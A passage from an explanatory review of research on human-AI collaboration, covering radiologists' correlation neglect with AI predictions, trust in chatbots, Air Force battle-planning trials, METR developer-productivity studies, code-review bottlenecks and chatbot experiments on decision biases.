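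The researchers looked for this pattern in the data. In 22.5% of readings, treating the prediction as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and in those readings the predictions increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would do no harm, and the predictions reduced the average error by 0.095. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the program predicted a very low chance of disease, which doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease.

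The direction of these errors is more certain than their size. In a version of the model that allowed for the overlap, the estimate of b was 0.53 instead of 0.26, though that version fitted the data worse. The formula itself may also be wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. After giving a probability, each participant saw an AI's verdict, such as "More likely Over 21", and could revise the answer. Participants changed their answers most when the verdict contradicted a confident belief. The weighted formula predicts small changes in those cases, and two other formulas fitted the data better.

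The photograph experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people count the same evidence twice. On average, people who already thought the chance was above about 62% became no surer when the AI agreed with them. They should have become surer if they treated its verdict as independent evidence. Fewer than half of the participants clearly showed this pattern individually. Still, people may be less likely to count evidence twice when a machine gives only a verdict than when it gives a probability.

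The radiologists underweighted a program that most of them would do better to follow. One of the researchers gave a possible reason in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. Radiologists spend years learning how far to rely on their own reading of an X-ray, but in the experiment they had 50 example predictions to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if these errors persist, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the program alone than to a radiologist who has seen the prediction.

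### What overlap does to an estimate

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, published by researchers at MIT and Northwestern University in February 2026, works out what correlation neglect costs when someone estimates a quantity, such as the width of a nodule. It uses four numbers:

- Prior precision (p) describes how much anyone knows before looking at the case. It is 1 divided by the variance of the quantity across all cases.
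- The person's precision (h) is 1 divided by the variance of the errors in the person's own evidence.
- The machine's precision (m) is the same for the machine's evidence.
- Overlap is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

The loss is the average squared error, so lower is better. Alone, the person has a loss of 1 / (p + h) and the machine 1 / (p + m). Write T for p + h + m. A person who sees the machine's answer and ignores the overlap has a loss of:

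1/T + 2 × overlap × m / T²

Such a person averages the prior expectation, their own evidence and the machine's evidence, each weighted by its share of T. If the three were independent, the squared error would be 1/T. Because the person and the machine share evidence, they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the extra term measures how much less their errors cancel.

If all three precisions equal 1, either party alone has a loss of 1/2. The table compares a person who ignores the overlap with one who allows for it perfectly:

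| Overlap | Loss if the person ignores it | Loss if the person allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

At an overlap of 0.75, the advice has no benefit. At full overlap, the pair does worse than either party alone. Suppose, for example, that nodules average 10 millimetres across and the radiologist's evidence points to 16. If the average and the evidence are equally precise, the best estimate is 13, halfway between them. The program has the same evidence and also reports 16. A radiologist who treats that report as new evidence averages 10, 16 and 16 and gets 14, which is too high because it counts the same evidence twice.

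If a person already has less than half of the machine's evidence, even a weak machine helps someone who ignores the overlap. When the overlap is above one half, the machine helps only if its precision exceeds (p + h) × (2 × overlap − 1). With p and h at 1, its precision must exceed 0.4 at an overlap of 0.6 and 1.0 at an overlap of 0.75. If the machine has twice as much evidence as the person, the overlap can't exceed one half.

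In the model, letting the machine decide alone eventually becomes the better choice as the machine improves. This holds only if the person never learns to allow for the overlap, because someone who did could never do worse than the machine. The model also assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the person knows exactly how precise each source is. Both of these assumptions are generous, and the paper does not test the model on people.

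### Yes-or-no decisions and trust

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) extended the framework to yes-or-no questions and added trust, meaning how much weight the person gives the machine's evidence. At a trust of 1, the person takes the evidence at face value. Values below 1 are under-trust, and values above 1 are over-trust.

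Some under-trust can offset double counting. Suppose positive scores are evidence for cancer, negative scores are evidence against it, and independent pieces of evidence add up. A radiologist sees a shadow worth +10 and two reassuring facts in the patient's history worth −8 each. The total is −6, so the radiologist correctly judges cancer unlikely. The program has only the shadow and reports +10. If the radiologist adds that score at full trust, the total becomes +4 and the judgment becomes wrong, because the shadow has been counted twice and the history only once. At a trust of 0.5, the radiologist adds only +5, so the total is −1 and the judgment remains correct.

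A person who distrusts a machine also discounts the new information it provides, so distrust is useful only when the machine mostly repeats what the person knows. Kong and colleagues prove that, if the person ignores this overlap completely, the machine can make the pair perform worse than the person alone only when the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, which is 0.5 at full trust and 0.75 at half trust. Even above that threshold, the machine does no harm if its evidence is informative enough. At an overlap of 0.9, its evidence must be at least 80% as informative as the person's at full trust, but only 60% at half trust.

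Their formula also shows why a stronger machine can make matters better or worse. Take a person who is right 76% of the time alone, ignores the overlap and trusts the machine fully:

| Machine alone | Pair, overlap 0.3 | Pair, overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| 65% | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| 76% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

With little overlap, each improvement in the machine adds mostly new evidence, and the pair improves steadily. With an overlap of 0.9, a weak machine repeats a small part of what the person knows. Making it somewhat stronger at first adds more repetition, which outweighs the evidence that only the person has. Once the machine covers nearly everything the person knows, counting it all twice no longer gives one part more weight than another, and the new evidence starts to improve the pair's judgments.

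If the person and the machine have exactly the same evidence, the pair in this model is as accurate as either alone. Counting that evidence twice doubles every score, which makes the person too confident but never turns a yes into a no. When the task is to estimate a quantity, as in the February paper, the same mistake shifts the estimate.

The losses in the table are less than one percentage point. They grow if the person also over-trusts the machine. At a trust of 2 and an overlap of 0.9, the worst loss is about 2.7 points. Double counting alone therefore seems a weak reason to withhold a machine's answer from someone making a yes-or-no decision. However, the table assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, which is rarely true in medicine. Kong and colleagues show that when one is more likely, harm is possible in a wider range of cases.

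An MIT press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, goes further than the paper, saying that with high overlap and strong correlation neglect, the team will do worse than either party alone, and worse still with a more capable AI. When yes and no are equally likely, the paper's theorem implies that the pair never does worse than its weaker member and that making the machine more capable eventually helps.

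### How far people trusted chatbots

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, then answered again after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People who used Llama were right about as often as its recommendations were. Those who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while its recommendations were right 88.4% of the time.

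Riedl and Weidmann found the opposite for GPT-4o on the same kind of questions. People who used the model did better than the model alone. The results probably differ because of what each analysis counted. Kong and colleagues kept only conversations in which the AI gave one definite answer, which may have excluded many of the questions that were hard for it.

The researchers estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight it deserved. This estimate probably overstates people's error. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in about 50 attempts. For 62% of the answers, the AI had been right every time or wrong every time, so the calculation treats its evidence as almost conclusive. Participants couldn't know this, because they saw a single answer and not the results of the repeated attempts.

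Simpler evidence also suggests that people trusted GPT-4o too little. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. Always accepting its recommendation would have raised their score by about three points, and would have required no information they didn't have.

ChatBench is a poor test of double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data are enough to rule out that people ignored the overlap completely, but not to determine how well people allowed for it. For now, the main evidence that people double-count a machine's advice is the experiment with radiologists.

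### Over-trust, and what experience changes

People can also give a machine's advice too much weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. On those cases, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

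Following wrong advice doesn't always mean over-trust, because anyone who gives a good adviser the right weight will sometimes do it. But these suggestions were right only 70% of the time, and the inexperienced readers seem to have followed most of the wrong ones. The problem may not be specific to machines. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice did similar damage whether or not it was labelled as AI.

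Radiologists under-trusted a program in one experiment and over-trusted suggestions in another. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. CheXpert gave probabilities, which a radiologist can move slightly towards, whereas a suggested rating is either accepted or rejected. Individuals also differ a good deal. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from CheXpert. Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. This makes sense, because radiologists need to know how likely they are to be wrong to judge when to defer.

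People also change how much weight they give a machine's advice as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

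The falling rejection rate might mean that radiologists had learned how reliable the software was, or that they had stopped checking it so carefully. We can't tell which from the rate of agreement, because it doesn't measure accuracy. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software didn't find, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those clots may have dissolved with treatment, but others were probably never there.

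## Does working with a machine save time?

Whether a machine saves time depends on how much of the work you time. A program may produce a first draft in seconds, but someone still has to check it, correct it and fit it into the rest of the work. Even if that person finishes sooner, the organization gets more done only if the people handling the other steps can keep up.

Suppose a job takes 10 hours: 4 for writing a draft and 6 for planning, checking and revising. A machine that cuts drafting time by 75%, to 1 hour, shortens the whole job by only 30%, to 7 hours. An extra 1.5 hours spent reviewing the machine's draft would halve that saving, and an extra 3 hours would eliminate it.

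Even an instant draft couldn't bring the job below 6 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share P of the time and becomes S times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − P) + P / S)

Here that is 1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 1.43.

### Battle plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has reported some of the largest time savings, which were in drafting. In 2025 it ran a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies and a military team built AI tools for the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle.

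The tools in DASH 2, held that summer, picked a weapon system for each target. They responded in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without them, with about the same accuracy, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need nearly 17 hours, so extra options save time only if the software also narrows them down.

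DASH 3, in September 2025, covered whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling and air defence suppression it would need. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article for the Air Force's public affairs service, reports these results:

| | Time to produce courses of action | Judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | under 1 minute | 97% (best system) |
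| People | about 19 minutes | 48% |

This compares plans made by machines with plans made by people, but doesn't measure how long a person and a machine took to settle on a plan. One officer who took part called some of the machines' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If an officer needs another ten minutes to finish such a plan, the time saved falls from 18 of the 19 minutes to about 8.

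The viability figures are also lopsided, because the 97% belongs to the best system and Henley gives no average for the others. The highest score among several systems is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. Henley also doesn't explain who judged the plans or how many there were, and the Air Force was describing its own simulation, in which staff had to add the effects of weather by hand. A drop from 19 minutes to one is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the difference in quality is much less certain.

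In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, who saw "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" in the early results. He gave no figures, and the analysis was still under way. Kendall's warning that a human in the loop will lose depends on how long the whole decision takes, which neither DASH 3 nor MASH has yet established.

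### Programmers who thought they were faster

Researchers have measured time to a finished result more carefully in software development. In one early experiment, AI made developers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. But language models are trained on many such servers, and the developers didn't have to fit theirs into a large existing project.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, designed a more realistic test. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers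 used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers listed the tasks before the draw, so they couldn't look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They also counted time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for, so the recorded time covered the work until it was finished.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

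Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish how much each factor mattered.

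They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the same projects, often got the core of a task right but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. Such work is a useful draft that a developer still has to finish.

The 19% figure is uncertain. The developers reported their own times, and 16 people working on familiar code can't represent the whole profession. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates a 66% to 79% chance that AI slows such work. If the effect varied as much between trials as effects do in medicine and economics, repeats of the trial could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase.

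The misjudgment is harder to explain away, and it matters more widely because many claims about time saved rely on workers' own estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR saw reasons to doubt estimates that high.

People can also overestimate the benefit because AI changes which tasks they take on. Suppose someone uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. They may feel ten times faster, but if the chart wasn't worth ten hours of their time, they haven't gained nine hours' worth of work.

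### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newcomers' tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, but METR had a more serious reason to distrust the results.

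By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that some refused to join the experiment, and that 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

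An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has ten tasks that take 4 hours each by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits the first six tasks but only two of the four that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 19%, from 32 hours to 26. If the developer submits none of those four, the measured saving is zero.

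METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from working without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. Becker and colleagues think developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026 and that the raw results understate the gain, but they call the data only very weak evidence of the size of that gain.

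Reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps, but the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that had slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer.

### Comparing one model with another

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving AI to everyone. In this pilot, all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

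Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, each working with a person, so it isn't comparable to the 19% slowdown from 2025, which compared having AI with not having it. Measuring what the people added would require comparing these teams with Fable 5 working alone. The pilot measured active human time, and a person who starts an agent and then does something else may save a lot of that time without finishing the job any sooner.

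Even so, such a large gain from switching to a newer model suggests that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

### Quality as well as time

Most office work has no automated test for whether it is finished, so a study of time saved must also measure quality. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment published in *Organization Science*, examines how AI affects people's performance, how they combine their expertise, and their social engagement. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

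### When the reviewers can't keep up

In a company, one person's finished work usually creates work for someone else. Programmers, for example, submit their code as "pull requests", which are bundles of changes that a colleague has to approve. If AI helps programmers submit more pull requests, their colleagues have more code to read.

Suppose a team submits 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 22. With AI, the team submits 25. The reviewers approve 22, so the company's output rises by 10% although its programmers produce 25% more. The other three changes are left waiting each week, and after ten weeks the backlog is 30.

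Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for such a bottleneck in records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, they could compare how each firm's work changed after adoption with how work changed over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. This comparison measures the effect of AI only if work would have changed similarly in both groups without it. The researchers think this is plausible because security checks and legal approval delayed adoption at some firms more than others for reasons unrelated to the firms' growth.

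| After a firm adopted | Lines of code | Saved changes ("commits") | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which suggest code | +12% | +9% | +5% |
| AI agents, which carry out tasks semi-independently | +30% | +20% | +23% |

All three increases for agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the rise in commits is.

The firms' output rose much less than the amount of code they produced. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms completed, and found small increases that could easily be zero. For agents, they can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that firms were completing harder tasks instead. Firms did not clearly use the saving to cut staff either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, although engineering jobs could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

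Review accounted for some of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. They had good reason to be careful, as researchers reported in METR's *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

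*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined four large app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use.

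The bottleneck may be temporary. Firms may need time to reorganize, and AI can take over some of the checking, much as it has reduced radiologists' reading workload in breast screening. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, before the release of the strongest current models.

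### How much faster a whole laboratory works

One would expect time savings to spread furthest at AI companies, which have the newest models and employees who know how to use them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. That doesn't make the company eight times as productive, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results, and AI can increase the amount of code without adding anything useful.

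In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated how much faster individual researchers might be. In his model, coding takes up a share β of a researcher's time before AI and becomes g times faster per hour. The researcher's overall speed-up is:

(β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 / (σ − 1))

The unknown is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Suppose coding took a third of the researcher's time and is now eight times faster:

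| σ | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 |

(At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the speed-up approaches g^β, which here is 2.)

A researcher who can run many more experiments may be able to choose them less carefully, which would mean a higher σ. Kwa argues that under standard assumptions, Anthropic's figure implies that coding agents alone have made its researchers more than twice as productive. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. If the elasticity were as low in AI research, the same increase in coding speed would achieve much less. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the model is more useful for identifying what the productivity gain depends on than for estimating its size.

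To measure Anthropic's progress directly, METR's researchers also spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

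Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The estimate is still the best sign so far that time saved by individuals can speed up an entire organization. It may not apply to ordinary firms, which can't score their output with automatic tests as easily.

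### When the machine is too fast for its partner

When a person and a machine have to act at the same time, a faster machine can make the pair slower. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in 2026 with a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many bowls of onion soup as they can. One player might put onions in a pot while the other plates and delivers the soup.

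The AI player learned the game by playing with copies of itself. In the first study, with 91 participants, it made one move per frame, far faster than a person can react. In the second, with 85 other participants, the researchers slowed the same AI to the pace of human players. They divided the mixed pairs' score by the score of either the human pairs or the AI pairs, whichever was higher, so a result above 1 would mean synergy.

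With the AI at full speed, the mixed pairs scored 0.13 and did worse than two people playing together. With the slower AI, they scored 0.75 and shared the work better. The AI handled more of the onions, and the person did more of the plating and delivery. With the full-speed AI, people had done most of every job themselves.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 exaggerates the improvement in the number of soups. Slowing the AI also slowed the pairs of AIs, which had been the best teams in the first study and were now only about as good as two people. The mixed pairs were therefore being compared with a weaker standard, and they still fell short of it. Two fast AIs would be the best choice if the only aim were to make soup quickly.

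The AI had also never practised with a partner slower than itself. Roessling and colleagues suggest training it with partners of many speeds, which might teach it to work around a slow human without slowing down.

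## Experiments on reducing human biases with AI

An AI assistant can weaken some classic biases in people's decisions and strengthen others. The best evidence comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that applies behavioural science to public policy. In August 2025, it gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of short hypothetical choices, most of them designed to trigger a particular bias, and varied how much help they got from a chatbot. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports large reductions in three biases and an increase in a fourth.

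### One chatbot and four biases

The chatbot, which BIT called Pip, was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with each question supplied in advance. BIT randomly assigned people to four groups, named after the large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot:

- No LLM: people answered without AI. This was the control group.
- Click for LLM: people could open the chatbot if they wanted to.
- Shown LLM: people got the chatbot's advice whether or not they looked for it.
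- Reflective LLM: the same, except that the chatbot asked questions to make people think and gave no answers.

BIT says in its summary that people in the Shown LLM group saw AI advice by default, but in its account of the method it says they had to send the chatbot at least one message before they could answer. The difference could matter because writing a message may make someone think harder about the question.

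A single answer can't reveal most of these biases, so BIT split each group in half and gave the two halves versions of the scenario that differed only in one detail, which shouldn't affect a rational choice. The difference between the two halves' answers measures the bias.

In the test of outcome bias, people imagined driving a taxi to the airport. An accurate app showed that 15% of drivers who took the express route arrived late, compared with 11% on the industrial route. The driver in the story took the industrial route. Half the people read that the passenger caught the flight, and half read that the taxi got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed it. One unlucky trip is a poor reason to switch to the route with more late arrivals. Without AI, the share of people who chose the express route for the next trip was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a caught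 one. In the Shown LLM group, the difference was 10 points.

BIT seems to have swapped the two halves of this scenario in its regression table. If so, about 65% of the control group chose the express route after a missed flight and 33% after a smooth trip, compared with about 31% and 20% of the Shown LLM group. The chatbot therefore also improved the choices of people who had no bad outcome to overreact to, which suggests it steered everyone towards the better route.

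In the test of the sunk-cost effect, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered them a better room for free. Half had paid the full $300, which they couldn't get back. The other half had paid a $30 deposit and owed $270 on the day. In the control group, about 23% of those who had paid the deposit kept the hotel, compared with 52% of those who had paid in full, a difference of 29 percentage points. In the Shown LLM group, the figures were about 16% and 32%, a difference of 16 points.

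Some of the 29 points may not be bias, because moving to the library saves the club $270 in one version and nothing in the other. An organizer who had already told the members where to go might reasonably change the venue to save $270 but not to get better parking.

To test anchoring, BIT asked people whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a number that it said was random. Half saw 100 and half saw 50,000. Everyone then estimated the true figure. In the control group, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people who had seen the larger number. In the Shown LLM group, it was about 2,000 higher. Dividing each shift by the gap between the anchors (50,000 − 100 = 49,900) gives a score of 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchor does:

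- No LLM: 24,000 / 49,900 ≈ 0.48
- Shown LLM: 2,000 / 49,900 ≈ 0.04

The regression table implies an even smaller shift for the Shown LLM group, of about 800 births, with median estimates of about 8,800 and 9,700, against roughly 600 and 24,000 in the control group. But this question has a factual answer, about 9,900, which the chatbot could supply, and many people probably copied the chatbot's figure. Their answers were much more accurate, but they may be no better at resisting an anchor when they have to make their own estimate.

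The decoy scenario offered a magazine subscription with online access for $59, or print and online together for $125. Half the people also saw a decoy, which was print alone for $125. BIT measured the decoy's effect as the drop in the share of people who chose the $59 subscription. That share fell by about 10 points in the control group, from 78% to 68%, and by about 30 points in the Shown LLM group, from 85% to 55%.

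The control group didn't show the usual decoy effect, because the share choosing the $125 bundle didn't rise. That implies about a tenth of people chose print alone, although they could have had online access too for the same price.

BIT tried out the chatbot and found a possible reason for the larger effect. When there were two options, the chatbot sometimes called the bundle's price a trick and pushed people towards the cheap subscription. When the decoy was added as a third option, the chatbot correctly warned that the decoy makes the bundle look attractive, but still recommended the bundle because it compared so well with the decoy.

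This table gives the size of each bias in all four groups. Some of the figures are calculations from BIT's regressions:

| | No LLM | Click for LLM | Shown LLM | Reflective LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Sunk-cost effect (points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Anchoring shift (births) | 24,000 | 9,600 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect (points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

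### Who finished the experiment

Many people gave up when they had to use the chatbot. In the control group, 94% of those who started also finished, compared with 83% in the Click for LLM group, 70% in the Shown LLM group and 65% in the Reflective LLM group. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, and the median time to finish rose from about six minutes in the control group to nearly ten in the last two groups.

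Random assignment makes groups comparable only if similar people remain in each. BIT found that people who finished tended to be younger and less likely to have a job than those who quit. If impatient people are more prone to bias and quicker to quit, the Shown LLM group would look less biased even if the chatbot had no effect.

BIT calculated how much this could matter in the worst case. The method removes the extra finishers from the control group and makes the most damaging assumption about how they answered. With completion rates of 94% and 70%, about 26% of the control group's finishers would have quit if they had been in the Shown LLM group. In the hotel scenario, the worst case is that all of these people kept the hotel if they had paid in full and chose the library if they had paid only the deposit. Without them, the share keeping the hotel would be:

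- Paid in full: (52 − 26) / 74 ≈ 35%
- Paid the deposit: 23 / 74 ≈ 31%

The control group's sunk-cost effect would then be only about 4 points, compared with 16 in the Shown LLM group. Real dropouts are very unlikely to divide so neatly, but BIT warns that some of its results in every scenario could shrink substantially or even reverse under such assumptions.

Dropouts are a smaller problem when comparing the Shown LLM and Reflective LLM groups. Both groups had to use the chatbot, took almost the same time, and finished at fairly similar rates, but outcome bias was 10 points in one and 25 in the other. The effort of consulting a chatbot can't easily explain that difference, so the chatbot's recommendations probably caused most of it.

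### Why reflection added so little

BIT had instructed the reflective chatbot to ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" None of the chatbot's effects on the four biases was statistically significant. Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, reached a similar result with ChatGPT. Their 434 participants made decisions before and after a single exchange with it. Ordinary ChatGPT reduced the effect of biases in every scenario. The researchers had expected a version instructed to encourage reflection to do better, but it did not. Participants may have done better the second time partly because they had another chance to think.

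Reflection may help only people who already know enough to find a better answer. A trainee doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis can notice a symptom that doesn't fit, but someone with no idea how many babies are born each day has little knowledge to use in revising a guess.

The reflective chatbot did affect people's answers to another of BIT's questions, a pair of moral dilemmas known as the trolley problem. In one, a woman can switch a runaway train onto a side track, killing one person to save five. In the other, a man can save five people by pushing someone in front of the train. In the control group, about 85% approved of switching the track and 14% approved of pushing. Among people who used the reflective chatbot, about 83% approved of switching and 27% approved of pushing. BIT suggests that the chatbot made people think about what the two cases have in common, so they answered more consistently.

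Greater consistency isn't necessarily an improvement here. Many philosophers see a real moral difference between the two acts, because pushing someone uses that person as a means of stopping the train. Since there is no agreed right answer, this result shows only that a chatbot's questions can change people's views.

*Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two experiments that put a live AI assistant inside an online survey. In one, the researchers changed the assistant's hidden instructions to counteract well-known decision biases and found remarkably large effects. In the other, they compared live conversations with screenshots of AI advice and found that screenshots can exaggerate the effect of the advice. Participants used the live assistant in very different ways, so an average effect may not describe most of them well.

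### Assistants that disagree with their users

A politically slanted assistant could also make people think harder. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* tested this in randomized trials with 2,500 people, who evaluated information with the help of politically slanted or neutral versions of GPT-4o. People with a slanted assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less "evaluative bias", which roughly means that their own leanings distorted their evaluations less. The benefits were larger when the assistant's slant opposed their own politics.

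Using a biased assistant is a surprising way to reduce bias. The researchers' explanation is that a neutral assistant may encourage people to accept its output without thinking, whereas a partisan one gives them something to argue with.

But people trusted the slanted assistants less. They underestimated how much the slanted assistants helped and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. Offering people two assistants, with slants on either side of their own views, closed this gap between how helpful the AI seemed and how well people performed with it. That seems a better design than one slanted assistant, since users can compare opposing arguments.

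The loss of trust could cancel the benefit when the assistant is used to persuade someone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics over three exchanges when they saw it as politically biased. A slanted assistant may therefore be more useful for challenging people's ideas in debate than for correcting their mistakes.

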